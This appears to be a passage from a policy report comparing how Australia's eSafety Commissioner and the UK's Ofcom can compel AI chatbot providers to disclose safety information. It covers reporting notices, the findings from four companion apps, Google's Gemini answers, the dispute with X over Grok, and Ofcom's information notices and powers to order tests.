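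The investigation powers are stronger. Under section 42, the Commissioner can investigate whether people in Australia can access the worst kinds of material on a service, and whether a company has breached a code or standard. She can begin without a complaint and seek information from anyone she thinks fit. Part 14 of the *Online Safety Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) provides powers to compel people to appear for examination, answer questions on oath or affirmation, and produce documents for inspection.

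This goes further than a reporting notice, under which the company writes its own account for the regulator. In an investigation, eSafety could ask to see the original red-teaming results and question the person responsible for them. It may also be able to question a model developer that does not provide the service, because section 42 refers to "persons", while sections 49 and 56 refer to the provider of the service.

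But eSafety must be conducting an investigation that the Act allows. Its inquiry into xAI under the standard for designated internet services qualifies, but a general study of how companion chatbots affect lonely people would not, unless there was a possible breach of a code or standard. The Act also allows investigations of complaints about cyberbullying, adult cyber-abuse and intimate images shared without consent. A complaint from a woman whose photograph someone had turned into a fake nude could therefore give eSafety grounds to investigate, even though the industry standard does not deal with systemic abuse of adults.

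Codes and standards can also require providers to assess risks, and providers in the three main categories must keep records of their compliance measures for two years. eSafety says that certain providers must also send it reports, either routinely or when it asks. For a standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT, the relevant instrument for the worst material is the Designated Internet Services Standard. What a provider must hand over depends on the particular code or standard, so eSafety may not be able to obtain every chatbot's full risk assessment this way. Where it can, it would learn more from the assessment than from a report written in response to a notice, because the company would have prepared the assessment to manage its own risks. Refusing to provide it would presumably also breach the standard, which carries a much larger penalty.

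Two narrower powers are less useful for chatbots. Section 194 covers users' identity and contact details, which might help eSafety find a person who made an illegal image but not learn why the filter failed. Section 63G covers compliance with Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The ban applies mainly to services with a significant social purpose, so most standalone chatbots fall outside it. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reports that in August a Senate committee backed a bill to strengthen eSafety's powers to investigate compliance with the ban, making them comparable to those of the competition and corporate regulators. X objected that eSafety could demand material about a service that only "may be" subject to the ban. It is unclear whether the bill has become law.

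### The replacement for reporting notices

Sections 49 and 56 may be repealed in about a year. The exposure draft of the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 7 September, would repeal the Expectations, the reporting notices, and the industry codes and standards 12 months after the bill becomes law. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. The House of Representatives had amended it, so the final wording may differ from the draft. But the new transparency and investigation powers were still among its main proposals that month, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

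Under the draft, eSafety could require "transparency reports" about the safety of a service for Australians. It could use a notice to require the provider to "address such questions, as are specified", which would settle the argument about whether eSafety may ask questions at all. The questions could concern the harms associated with a service, the features that increase risk, or the provider's performance against a benchmark. They would no longer need to refer to the Expectations. eSafety could therefore ask which datasets a company used to train its model, if it was satisfied that the notice would serve a purpose such as making the service's safety more transparent.

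The draft keeps the reporting periods of six to 24 months, the minimum of 28 days and the limit to what a provider is "capable" of. It sets the penalty for not complying at 6,000 units, 12 times the current number, or about A$10.9 million for a company if a unit is worth A$364. The penalty for breaching the duty of care itself could be far higher, at up to 5% of global revenue (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

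For chatbots, eSafety could gain most from access to documents. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the legislation requires annual written risk assessments. In the draft, a provider would also have to assess any change to its service that could introduce new risks before making it, keep each assessment for at least six years, and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. eSafety could also demand documents and answers about compliance with almost any part of the Act from any person it had reason to believe could provide them, including a developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot.

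## What have Australian notices revealed about generative AI so far?

The most detailed answers so far come from four small companies that run AI companion apps. eSafety gave reporting notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi in October 2025 and published a summary of their answers in March 2026. The companies disclosed how many safety staff they had, how much they relied on other firms' models, and which models ran without filters. None gave eSafety a clear figure for how often its filters failed. Google has also answered questions about its chatbot, Gemini. X has received questions about Grok, but eSafety does not appear to have published any answers.

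### Why eSafety chose companion apps

According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, eSafety sent the notices on 16 October 2025, and they covered 1 July to 30 September. Those three months are half the minimum reporting period in the Act, so eSafety presumably thinks the minimum applies only to periodic notices.

When eSafety announced the notices, it said Character.AI reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025. The other three apps are much less popular. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and fewer than 1% had used Chub AI or Nomi. Some 79% had used some kind of AI companion or assistant, and most of those had used an assistant.

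eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) includes an April briefing in which officials explain why ChatGPT and Grok did not receive notices. Besides a service's Australian usage and published safety information, eSafety considers whether a notice would help the provider understand Australian rules. It generally limits a one-off round to about four companies, because a larger number delays review and publication. The officials also mentioned that X had challenged an earlier notice about Grok. They left open the possibility of notices to more AI companies, but the next round, in April 2026, went to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. Of the 35 reporting notices that eSafety had given by then, these four appear to be the only ones to companies whose main product is a chatbot.

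eSafety asked what data went into the models, how the companies fine-tuned them (trained them further for a particular purpose), whether they red-teamed them, and how they checked users' prompts and the models' replies. It also asked about age checks, staffing, enforcement of the terms of service, and whether the apps could detect that a user was becoming distressed. The companies had to give the name, version number and origin of every model in live use. For every safety tool, eSafety wanted an error rate and a confidence score, which is the tool's own estimate of how likely a decision is to be correct.

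All four companies answered, including Chub AI, which had blocked Australian users two weeks before it received the notice.

### Staff, complaints and models

The staff numbers are for 30 September 2025. The complaint figures are worldwide totals for the three months and include only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
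|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not in its terms | 0 |
| Confirmed reports of self-harm material | 642 | 28 | Not in its terms | 2 |
| Proprietary models | 33% | 44% | 0% | 17% |
| Models from other developers | 67% | 56% | 100% | 83% |

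Character.AI's 37 people included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent no more than 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had only seven staff in total, and told eSafety that they spent some time on safety but none had a dedicated safety role.

The complaint figures are a poor guide to which app is safest. Character.AI has more users than the others to make reports, and more moderators to confirm them. Chub AI's terms did not specifically mention self-harm, so moderators had no rule against which to confirm a report of it. All 47 of its child abuse reports came from trusted flaggers, which are people or organisations with recognised expertise, and all concerned drawings. Nomi users cannot share their characters with each other, so the only person likely to see illegal material there is the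 one who prompted for it, who has little reason to report it.

eSafety published the companies' model counts as percentages. The smallest totals that fit those percentages are 27 models at Character.AI, nine each at Chai and Chub AI, and six at Nomi. If those totals are right, 11% of Chai's models is a single model.

Chub AI used only community models, which people adapt and share on sites such as Hugging Face, though it had fine-tuned 56% of them further. Two-thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones. Companies did not always fully control the models they called proprietary. Nomi said it did no initial training of its own, so its proprietary model presumably started as another developer's. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's proprietary models, and Chai relied on that partner for its safety mechanisms.

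### Training data

The published figures on screening initial training data cover only proprietary models. Chai said it had used classifiers and language analysis tools to look for new child abuse material, self-harm material and pornography in the data for 75% of its proprietary models. eSafety considered the other 25% out of scope because they did not produce text, images or video. Character.AI reported the same kind of screening for 79% of its proprietary models. For another 11%, it relied on datasets that other companies had already cleaned, and the rest were out of scope.

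These percentages are smaller as a share of all the models each company used. Chai's screening covered 75% of 44%, or about a third of its models, and Character.AI's covered about a quarter. Nomi and Chub AI did no initial training of their own. eSafety accepts that a provider may not know what data another company used to train a model, so it could not use the notices to establish what data was used to train most of the models behind these apps.

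None of the companies reported using hash-matching on the training data for proprietary models. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known illegal material. Chai and Nomi said they did not train models on images, which makes the lack of hash-matching less worrying for them. Character.AI relied on other companies' data cleaning for its non-text models.

Character.AI, Chai and Nomi also used users' conversations to fine-tune their models. Without screening, one user's sexual role-play or discussion of self-harm could influence how a companion responds to another user. Character.AI said it screened the fine-tuning data for all its models, and Chai said it removed harmful content before training. Nomi had a classifier for child abuse and self-harm material. Chub AI, which did not fine-tune on users' conversations, looked for new child abuse material in the fine-tuning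 data for only 11% of its models, and did not screen any of that data for self-harm material or pornography.

### Age checks, filters and red-teaming

None of the four had robust age checks during the reporting period. They relied on app-store ratings, users stating their own age, or both. Chai took no action even when it found a user below its minimum age, while the other three said they permanently banned or suspended such accounts.

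Character.AI had the most complete filters. It reported checking prompts on all its models, and replies on all those that eSafety considered relevant. Chub AI checked prompts on 56% of its models against a list of banned words and phrases, to catch requests for new child abuse material. It did not filter prompts for self-harm or pornography. Instead of checking replies, it chose models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Chai did not filter prompts on 22% of its models, and the partner that hosted one of its models checked prompts but not replies.

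Nomi did not check prompts for new child abuse material on a third of its models, or for self-harm and pornography on half of them. It also did not check replies for new child abuse material on half its models. Its other results for replies are unclear because eSafety published two sets of figures. In the main findings, Nomi did not check replies for self-harm material on 17% of its models or for pornography on 33%, but the description of the accompanying chart gives these figures as 83% and 67%. One version seems to show the share of models that had checks instead of the share that did not, but it is impossible to tell which version is right.

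eSafety's account of Chai and self-harm is also hard to follow. One of its key findings is that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in prompts. But Chai told the regulator that in such cases it switched to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai was also introducing a new system for redirecting these messages, so it may have been describing something that did not work fully until later. eSafety did not explain the discrepancy.

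All four companies said they did some red-teaming. Character.AI and Chai said they tested all the models in live use, whereas Chub AI and Nomi tested only some. Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm tests. Chub AI made no changes as a result of its testing. eSafety did not publish how often any model failed, so outsiders cannot compare the results.

Some answers could cause legal trouble for the companies. eSafety says its mandatory standards require companion apps to report both known and new child abuse material. Character.AI said it reported known material in prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects such reports, but did not report new material in prompts. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported child abuse material to the Center or the police. Nomi gave users who repeatedly prompted for such material a seven-day suspension.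 A company would be unlikely to disclose any of this in a voluntary transparency report, so I think these admissions are the best evidence that the notices were worthwhile.

### What eSafety could not find out

The questions about error rates produced little information. Chub AI said it did not have an error rate or confidence score for any of its tools. Nomi had figures for some tools more than a year earlier but no longer recorded them. Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low and gave no confidence scores, explaining that many of its tools make only a yes-or-no decision.

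Character.AI said that its monitoring did not produce an error rate or confidence score, but that it did measure precision (the share of flagged items that are actually harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags). A company can use recall to estimate how much harmful material its classifier misses, which is most of what eSafety needed to know. The published summary gives no precision or recall figures for Character.AI, so it is unclear whether eSafety obtained them. In future, eSafety could ask for recall directly, along with a description of the test data.

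The Act requires a company to answer only as far as it is capable, and eSafety seems not to have pressed companies for fuller answers. Its April briefing listed X Corp, Google and Telegram as the only companies it had taken action against over their responses to notices.

eSafety did not run technical tests to check the answers, and it expressly avoided commenting on how well the companies' tools worked. A model with a filter therefore counts as covered whether the filter catches nearly everything or almost nothing. In a statement marking ten years in the role, the Commissioner called for stronger powers to examine AI systems independently, and argued that companies' assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

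The answers may also be of little use for understanding other chatbots. A company with seven employees has different records from OpenAI or Google, and may have good reasons not to measure things that larger companies measure routinely. The reporting period was too short to show whether any of the four was improving.

### What changed afterwards

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia. Nomi promised further age checks and added a hidden instruction for each companion to reject child abuse content and encouragement of self-harm. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. In its March announcement, eSafety called the improved age checks and Chub AI's departure positive developments. It wrote that the changes at Character.AI and Chub AI followed "the transparency notice process".

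For Chub AI, this is true only if the process includes the discussions before the notice. The company blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before eSafety gave it the notice. According to the April briefing, it made that decision while eSafety was talking to it about protecting children, so those talks may well have contributed. eSafety sent the notice anyway because it had no guarantee that Chub AI would stay out of Australia. Before the block, Chub AI had shown Australians who searched for certain companions a message saying that the law restricted some content and that they should use a VPN, which hides a user's location. Some former users therefore already know how to get around the block.

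Chai told eSafety that it was not providing free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026". New industry codes on age-restricted material took effect on March 9th. They require companion apps either to prevent sexually explicit content or to check users' ages. The timing suggests that Chai was responding at least partly to the codes. A child with access to a payment card can still subscribe, so the paywall does not serve as an age check.

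The same codes could explain the changes at Character.AI and Nomi. Industry had drafted the codes and eSafety had registered them before it issued the notices, so all of the companies could see what would be required. It is hard to credit the notices with more than encouraging the companies to act sooner. They may have done that, particularly as eSafety consulted the companies again before publishing its report and included their improvements in it.

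### Google's answers about Gemini

The March 2024 notices on terrorist and violent extremist material went to six large platforms and covered 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024. Google's notice included Gemini. Google told eSafety that it had red-teamed Gemini for terrorist material and child abuse material. It used classifiers to scan text prompts for child abuse material and checked uploaded images against databases of known abuse material. It did neither for terrorist material, even though it already used hash-matching to detect known terrorist material on YouTube and Google Drive. This finding is useful because it identifies a specific safeguard that Google could have considered for Gemini.

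The complaint figures received more prominence and turned out to be less reliable. eSafety originally reported that Google had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist material from Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. Google could not say how many of either it had confirmed. In May 2025 Google pointed out that the 258 were all the reports reviewed under Gemini's "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover more than terrorism, so the number about terrorist material could be anything up to 258. eSafety published a correction in July. Its original report had mentioned the policy in a table but not in the headline findings.

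Google answered in May 2024 and eSafety published in March 2025, more than a year after the reporting period ended. For the companion apps, about five months passed between notice and publication. During either delay, a chatbot provider could have replaced the model that its answers describe.

### X and Grok

In its March 2024 notice to X, eSafety asked about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material, according to eSafety's April briefing. X challenged the notice, and eSafety published the other companies' responses but none from X. The Tribunal later ruled that questions must relate to the Expectations and sent the decision back to eSafety.

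The hearing in July 2025 also raised the question of whether a chatbot can produce terrorist material, as The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘MechaHitler’ could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025) reports. Days earlier, xAI had apologised for antisemitic posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Chris Berg, an economics professor who gave evidence for X, argued that a language model has no intent, and that material counts as terrorist or extremist because of what the user intends. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor who gave evidence for eSafety, replied that people make decisions at every stage of an AI system's development, so human intent is involved. He thought some of Grok's recent output met the definition of violent extremist material.

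eSafety had partly anticipated this argument. Its guidance to recipients of the notices included material that promotes violent extremist ideologies "whether intentionally or unintentionally", as eSafety explained in the correction to Google's figures. On that wording, X could not avoid questions about Grok merely by showing that software has no intentions. X also told the Tribunal that a Grok feature which gives context on posts could help to detect or address extremist material, so it was relying on Grok as a safety measure while disputing whether a model could produce such material.

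In January 2026, eSafety referred to earlier questions to X about Grok and child sexual exploitation, but it is unclear which notices it meant. The February 2023 notice on child sexual exploitation covered a period that ended before xAI launched Grok, and X is not one of the companies that must report periodically. After the scandal over sexualised images, eSafety sought information about Grok through its investigations of X and xAI, but it has not published their responses.

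### The periodic notices

In July 2024 eSafety gave periodic notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. Every six months for two years, they must answer the same questions about child sexual exploitation and the sexual extortion of children and adults. eSafety published reports in August 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, and plans a fourth.

The questions cover both real and AI-generated child abuse material, according to eSafety's February announcement. But in them eSafety seems to treat generative AI mainly as another source of illegal images that platforms should detect, which is a different problem from stopping a chatbot from making them. The main findings eSafety listed from the second report concern email, cloud storage, video calls and similar services. The third report focused on sexual extortion. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response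 to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that platforms were failing to use language analysis to spot the scripts offenders reuse.

Periodic notices could still work well for chatbots, because repeated questions show what has changed. In the second report, for example, Discord said it had started using hash-matching to find known child abuse videos. A periodic notice could require Character.AI to report every six months what share of self-harm content its classifier detects. Another could require Nomi, which stopped recording error rates, to say each time whether it had resumed.

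## Which chatbots can Ofcom question, and what can it demand?

Ofcom can question the provider of any chatbot that lets users share content with each other, searches the web or can produce pornography. The *Online Safety Act 2023* does not yet cover a chatbot that does none of these things, because ministers have not used their power to extend it. Its provider may still have to answer Ofcom, which can send a binding notice to anyone who appears to hold information it needs. That probably includes a developer whose model runs inside another company's service.

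### Three routes into the Act

The Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot can qualify by itself or as part of a larger service, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Search services include any service that lets users search more than one website or database, so a chatbot that searches the web before answering qualifies, but a shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's help pages probably does not.

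A chatbot provider's duties depend on which kind of regulated service it offers. Ofcom explained in a 2024 open letter about generative AI that providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk that users will encounter harmful content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and make illegal posts easy to report. They have further duties to children if children are likely to use the service. A service that publishes pornography has a much narrower duty, which is to keep children out with highly effective age checks.

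The route also affects what Ofcom can ask, because it must connect each notice to one of its functions under the Act. The user-to-user and search duties apply only to material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom may therefore have a good reason to ask about only some of a chatbot's output.

### Four chatbots

Grok on X falls under the Act because X is a user-to-user service. When somebody asks the Grok account for a picture and it replies in public, other users can see the result. Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share on such a service like material made by a person.

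This argument may be weak because section 3 of the Act refers to content that "a user" generates, uploads or shares, and the Grok account arguably belongs to the platform. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content. Ofcom could reply that the person who typed the request generated the picture, using Grok as a tool, or that the picture became user content as soon as somebody reposted it. Both replies are weaker for a private conversation with Grok inside X, which no other user sees.

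The Online Safety Act covers only some of what standalone Grok does. The search duties apply to what Grok finds on the web, and xAI must have age checks if Grok can produce pornography. Ofcom can therefore ask xAI how it keeps children away from explicit images, but Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how standalone Grok created illegal ones. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarked that seeing why Ofcom would investigate X but not xAI takes more than a superficial understanding of the Act.

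A general assistant that can search the web, such as ChatGPT, is a search service. The search duties apply to the parts of an answer that come from a search, but users may not be able to tell which parts those are. Ofcom could easily justify asking how the provider filters search results about suicide. To ask about answers that involve no search, it would need to explain how they are relevant to the search duties. It could do so if, for example, the same classifier checked answers produced with and without a search.

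A companion app is outside the Act if each user talks only to a private character that does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Nomi's users cannot share their characters, so only search or pornography could bring the app under the Act. An app on which people publish characters for others to use is presumably a user-to-user service. Under Australian law, both kinds of app would usually be designated internet services.

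Ofcom has used the pornography route to investigate age checks at Novi, which provides an AI companion service. Ofcom can use this route to find out how Novi establishes users' ages and what explicit material the companion can produce, but it would need another basis to ask how the companion responds when a user talks about self-harm.

### The investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent the first binding requests for information a week later. It initially examined whether X had met its duties on illegal content and child protection, including whether it had carried out adequate risk assessments. On 3 February Ofcom said it was not investigating xAI, and explained why the Act limited what it could do about standalone Grok. It was still sending requests to X at that point.

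By October, Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information", according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could reach pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

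Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside X's duties to children without deciding whether the company had complied with them. The case still covers the central complaint about Grok, since non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material are both illegal. Ofcom can return to the duties to children if new information emerges.

The investigation was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom appears not to have issued a provisional decision by early December. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must set out its case to the company in a provisional notice and consider the response before making a final decision. The clearest result of the compulsory requests so far is a repair to an age gate. Ofcom has not published X's answers about Grok, and UK law restricts what it may disclose.

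The Information Commissioner's Office, a separate regulator that enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers both the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies had safeguards against using personal data to make harmful images.

### Has Parliament extended the Act to all chatbots?

Not all chatbot providers have to follow the illegal content duties yet. After the Grok affair, the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make them all do so, as Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports. In March it proposed changes to two bills already before Parliament. One of the bills became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, according to *Online Safety* by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

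That Act gave ministers a power, in a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act, to bring more chatbots under Ofcom's supervision later, but it did not add any itself. Ministers would do this through regulations, a form of secondary legislation that can change the law without another Act. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use the power to strengthen the regulation of AI-generated content considerably.

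On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The new duties have no start date yet. The government is consulting only on how to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

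The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport describes plans that would require providers to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material, and then lower that risk. Ofcom could then ask about a standalone chatbot's filters and red-teaming to check the provider's risk assessment.

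The proposal still seems narrower than the duties on social networks. Social networks must protect children from some legal material, such as content that promotes eating disorders (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*), whereas the government's announcement concerns illegal content. The new duties would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, but might not cover one that coaches a teenager in extreme dieting.

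### What an information notice can require

For now, Ofcom relies on the powers it has had since the Act came into force. The main one is the power to issue information notices under section 100. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) describes how it expects to use this and the related powers, but does not bind Ofcom.

Ofcom usually sends a draft first, so that the recipient can point out unclear questions or unrealistic deadlines. It may skip this step in an investigation, particularly if it fears that somebody will destroy documents. The final notice can be plain. The one Ofcom emailed to the message board 4chan, published as *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information*, names the service and lists the sections of the Act that the investigation covers.

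Recipients must search for the information and explain any gaps. If an answer is unclear or incomplete, Ofcom can ask a follow-up question without issuing a new notice, and the recipient is still legally required to answer. Ofcom can also demand documents that a company keeps outside the UK, and can require the company or its officers to explain a document they have provided.

For chatbots, the power to make a company generate information may be the most useful part of section 100. Ofcom reads this power as allowing it to require tests. It can specify the test data or supply its own, and it generally expects to receive totals, averages or percentages instead of records about individual users.

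To find out how well a chatbot refuses requests to undress people in photographs, Ofcom could, for example, give the provider 1,000 test prompts, set the test conditions, and require it to report how many produced a prohibited image. If the provider then changed its filter, Ofcom could order the same test again. In Australia, some companion apps told eSafety that they had no error rates to report. A British provider would find it harder to rely on that answer, because Ofcom could order a test to measure them.

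Ofcom does not expect to require open-ended or continuous testing, and it prefers companies to use a test environment separate from the public version. It must also keep any demand proportionate to its purpose, so the maker of a small companion app might reasonably object to building an expensive testing system to answer one minor question.

Section 100(3) also lets Ofcom watch a test or see a system operating in real time. In practice, an employee would probably share a screen on a video call and enter prompts while Ofcom watched which ones the classifier blocked. Ofcom could not take control of the service. It can use this power even if the provider has no premises in the UK, but expects to reserve it for serious or complex cases.

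### Powers over people and premises

The other powers mostly apply to providers of services that the Act already covers.

| Power | Who must comply | Minimum notice in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice (section 100) | Providers, certain supporting companies and anyone else who appears to hold the information | None |
| Remote viewing (section 100(3)) | Providers and certain supporting companies | 7 days |
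| Information about a child who has died (section 101) | Providers and certain supporting companies | None |
| Naming a senior manager (section 103) | Providers that are companies or other organisations | None |
| Skilled person's report (section 104) | Providers, with help from staff, suppliers and others | None |
| Interview (section 106) | A provider's current and former officers and staff | None |
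| Entry without a warrant (Schedule 12) | Occupiers of premises used to provide the service | 7 days |
| Audit (Schedule 12) | Providers | 28 days |
| Entry with a warrant (Schedule 12) | People at premises used to provide the service | None |

The supporting companies in the table include payment services, advertising networks and app stores. Ofcom can also send an information notice to a company that used to provide a covered service, about the period when it provided one. If a companion app withdrew from Britain, as Chub AI did from Australia, Ofcom could still ask what happened before the app left.

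Section 101 lets Ofcom obtain information for a coroner investigating a child's death. It can ask what the child saw on a service, how the child came to see it, and what the child did in response. Ofcom can also issue data preservation notices in such cases, according to its freedom of information response *Section 100 and 101 Online Safety Act*. But section 101 concerns the use of regulated services, so it probably would not let Ofcom obtain the child's conversations with a companion chatbot that falls outside the Act.

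A notice can require a provider to name an individual senior manager, rather than a team, who is in a position to ensure that the provider complies. The manager can commit an offence by not taking all reasonable steps to prevent certain failures, so a request for red-teaming results is more likely to reach someone with the authority to release them.

A skilled person is an outside expert who reports to Ofcom on a possible breach or the risk of one. Ofcom can appoint the expert or make the provider do so, and the provider pays either way. The provider's current and former workers, and companies that supply it with relevant services, must give whatever help the expert reasonably needs. A skilled person's report could suit an investigation of a chatbot's classifiers, since Ofcom may not have enough specialists of its own. Ofcom can use this power only if it considers the report necessary, and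 it expects to do so less often than it sends information notices.

Ofcom can hold interviews only once it has opened an investigation. It can summon an engineer who has left the company or lives abroad, and may hold the interview by video. An engineer might be able to explain why a company released an image tool despite poor test results, even if nobody wrote the reason down.

Ofcom's powers to enter premises and carry out audits apply only in the UK. During an audit, it can inspect documents and equipment, have the provider demonstrate how its systems work, and interview staff who are willing. It can also make the provider pay reasonable costs.

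To get a warrant, Ofcom must persuade a magistrate that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and that relevant material is on the premises. It must also meet a further condition, such as showing that the occupier has refused entry or that advance notice would defeat the purpose of entering. Officers with a warrant can seize documents and equipment. Much of what Ofcom would want from an AI company may be on servers in other countries, but a warrant covers electronic information that officers can access from the premises. Ofcom does not expect to enter premises often.

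### Fines and criminal offences

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to comply with an information notice. It can also impose daily penalties. The same maximum fine applies to breaching a safety duty, so a provider has less reason not to respond than in Australia, where ignoring a reporting notice carries a far smaller penalty than breaking an industry standard.

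Ofcom can also hold a provider's parent, subsidiary or sister company liable where appropriate. That could matter for X, because SpaceX owns both X and xAI. Fines may be far below the maximum, like the £30,000 that Ofcom imposed on a pornography provider in September. In its freedom of information reply, Ofcom listed provisional decisions about unanswered notices involving Kick Online Entertainment, 8579 LLC and Im.ge. It had three more investigations open, and none of the six cases involved a major AI company.

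Failing to comply with a notice is also a criminal offence, punishable by a fine. A provider has a defence if complying in time was not reasonably practicable and it has since done everything reasonable to comply. The maximum penalty rises to two years in prison for knowingly or recklessly giving false information, encrypting an answer so that Ofcom cannot understand it, or destroying information to keep it from Ofcom. Individuals can go to prison, including a named senior manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent one of these offences.

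Ofcom cannot prosecute a provider for ignoring a notice if it has already fined the provider for the same failure. Before prosecuting, it must also have issued a final decision ordering the provider to comply, and the deadline must have passed. According to Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act has since made individuals criminally liable when a company disobeys an Ofcom decision about intimate images. This liability covers failures to correct a breach, not failures to answer Ofcom's questions.

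The planned regulations could leave a gap. Section 109, which creates the main offences, applies only to providers of the three existing kinds of service it names. Unless ministers also amend section 109, adding a fourth category for AI services would not make it a crime for providers of AI services to lie in response to a notice. The remote viewing power also depends on a list of recipients that does not mention AI services.

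### Can Ofcom question a model developer?

Section 100(5) lists who can receive an information notice. The last entry covers any other person who appears to Ofcom to have the required information, or to be able to obtain or generate it, whether or not that person runs an online service. Ofcom likewise says it can send a notice to anyone who holds relevant information that it considers necessary.

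A model developer can therefore receive a notice even if the Act does not cover its own chatbot. The harder condition to meet is in section 100(1), which requires that Ofcom need the information to exercise one of its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise one. Whether a notice to a developer is lawful thus depends mainly on how Ofcom intends to use the information.

The condition is easiest to meet when the model runs inside a covered service. X has to assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal images, and the Grok model affects that risk. If X does not have the red-teaming results for the model, Ofcom could ask xAI for them to check X's assessment. Ofcom could do so even though standalone Grok is largely outside the Act, because the notice would concern X's duties. The same would apply to an independent developer that supplied the model for a companion app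 on which users share characters.

Ofcom can also ask questions to find out whether the Act covers a service. It might ask a standalone chatbot's provider whether the model searches more than one website, whether users can share its answers with each other, and whether it can produce pornography. Even if all three answers are no, they help Ofcom decide whether to exercise its functions. That purpose would not justify demanding every safety test the company had ever run.

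Research is the most doubtful basis for demanding information. Section 100(6) allows Ofcom to require information for research or reports on "online safety matters", and for preparing codes of practice and guidance. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published in November with supporting research, examines how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. Ofcom could plausibly send notices to companion providers for a similar project.

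Suppose Ofcom asked the provider of a one-to-one chatbot outside the Act for its complete records on suicidal users. Ofcom could argue that the research would help it understand risks on services it does regulate, some of which use similar models. The provider could answer that Ofcom was really investigating a service Parliament had left out. It could add that the demand was too large for a discussion paper, because section 100(4) requires Ofcom's demands to be proportionate to how it will use the information. A request for summary figures would be much easier to defend. Ofcom's guidance also says that information provided voluntarily is sometimes more suitable for general background work.

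A developer that does not itself provide a covered service would face fewer consequences for refusing to give Ofcom information. Ofcom could take enforcement action and fine it, but the offences in section 109 would not apply. Ofcom could not interview the developer's staff under section 106, and could enter its offices under Schedule 12 only if a provider of a covered service used them.

The developer might also dispute an order to run tests. Section 100 does not mention a general power to require tests, and Ofcom infers one partly from the wording on remote viewing, which does not extend to "any other person". Ofcom can reasonably answer that the power to make recipients generate information covers everyone on the list.

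Ofcom may be able to get around some of these limits by using the Act's category of "ancillary services", which includes services that directly or indirectly help to provide all or part of a regulated service. A company that supplies the model for a chatbot inside a social network seems to fit that description. If so, Ofcom could require it to allow remote viewing. But Ofcom's guidance does not mention model developers, and its examples are payment services, search engines and advertising technology. A skilled person's report could be a safer option, because companies that supply relevant services to the provider must assist.

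Ofcom's dealings with xAI leave the scope of section 100 unclear. In February, Ofcom described its requests to X as legally binding, but did not say the same of its questions to xAI. Even if Ofcom sent xAI a formal notice, it may have done so on the basis that xAI might be a provider of pornography, rather than under its wider power to require information from anyone who has relevant information.

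## Which chatbots does the EU Digital Services Act cover?
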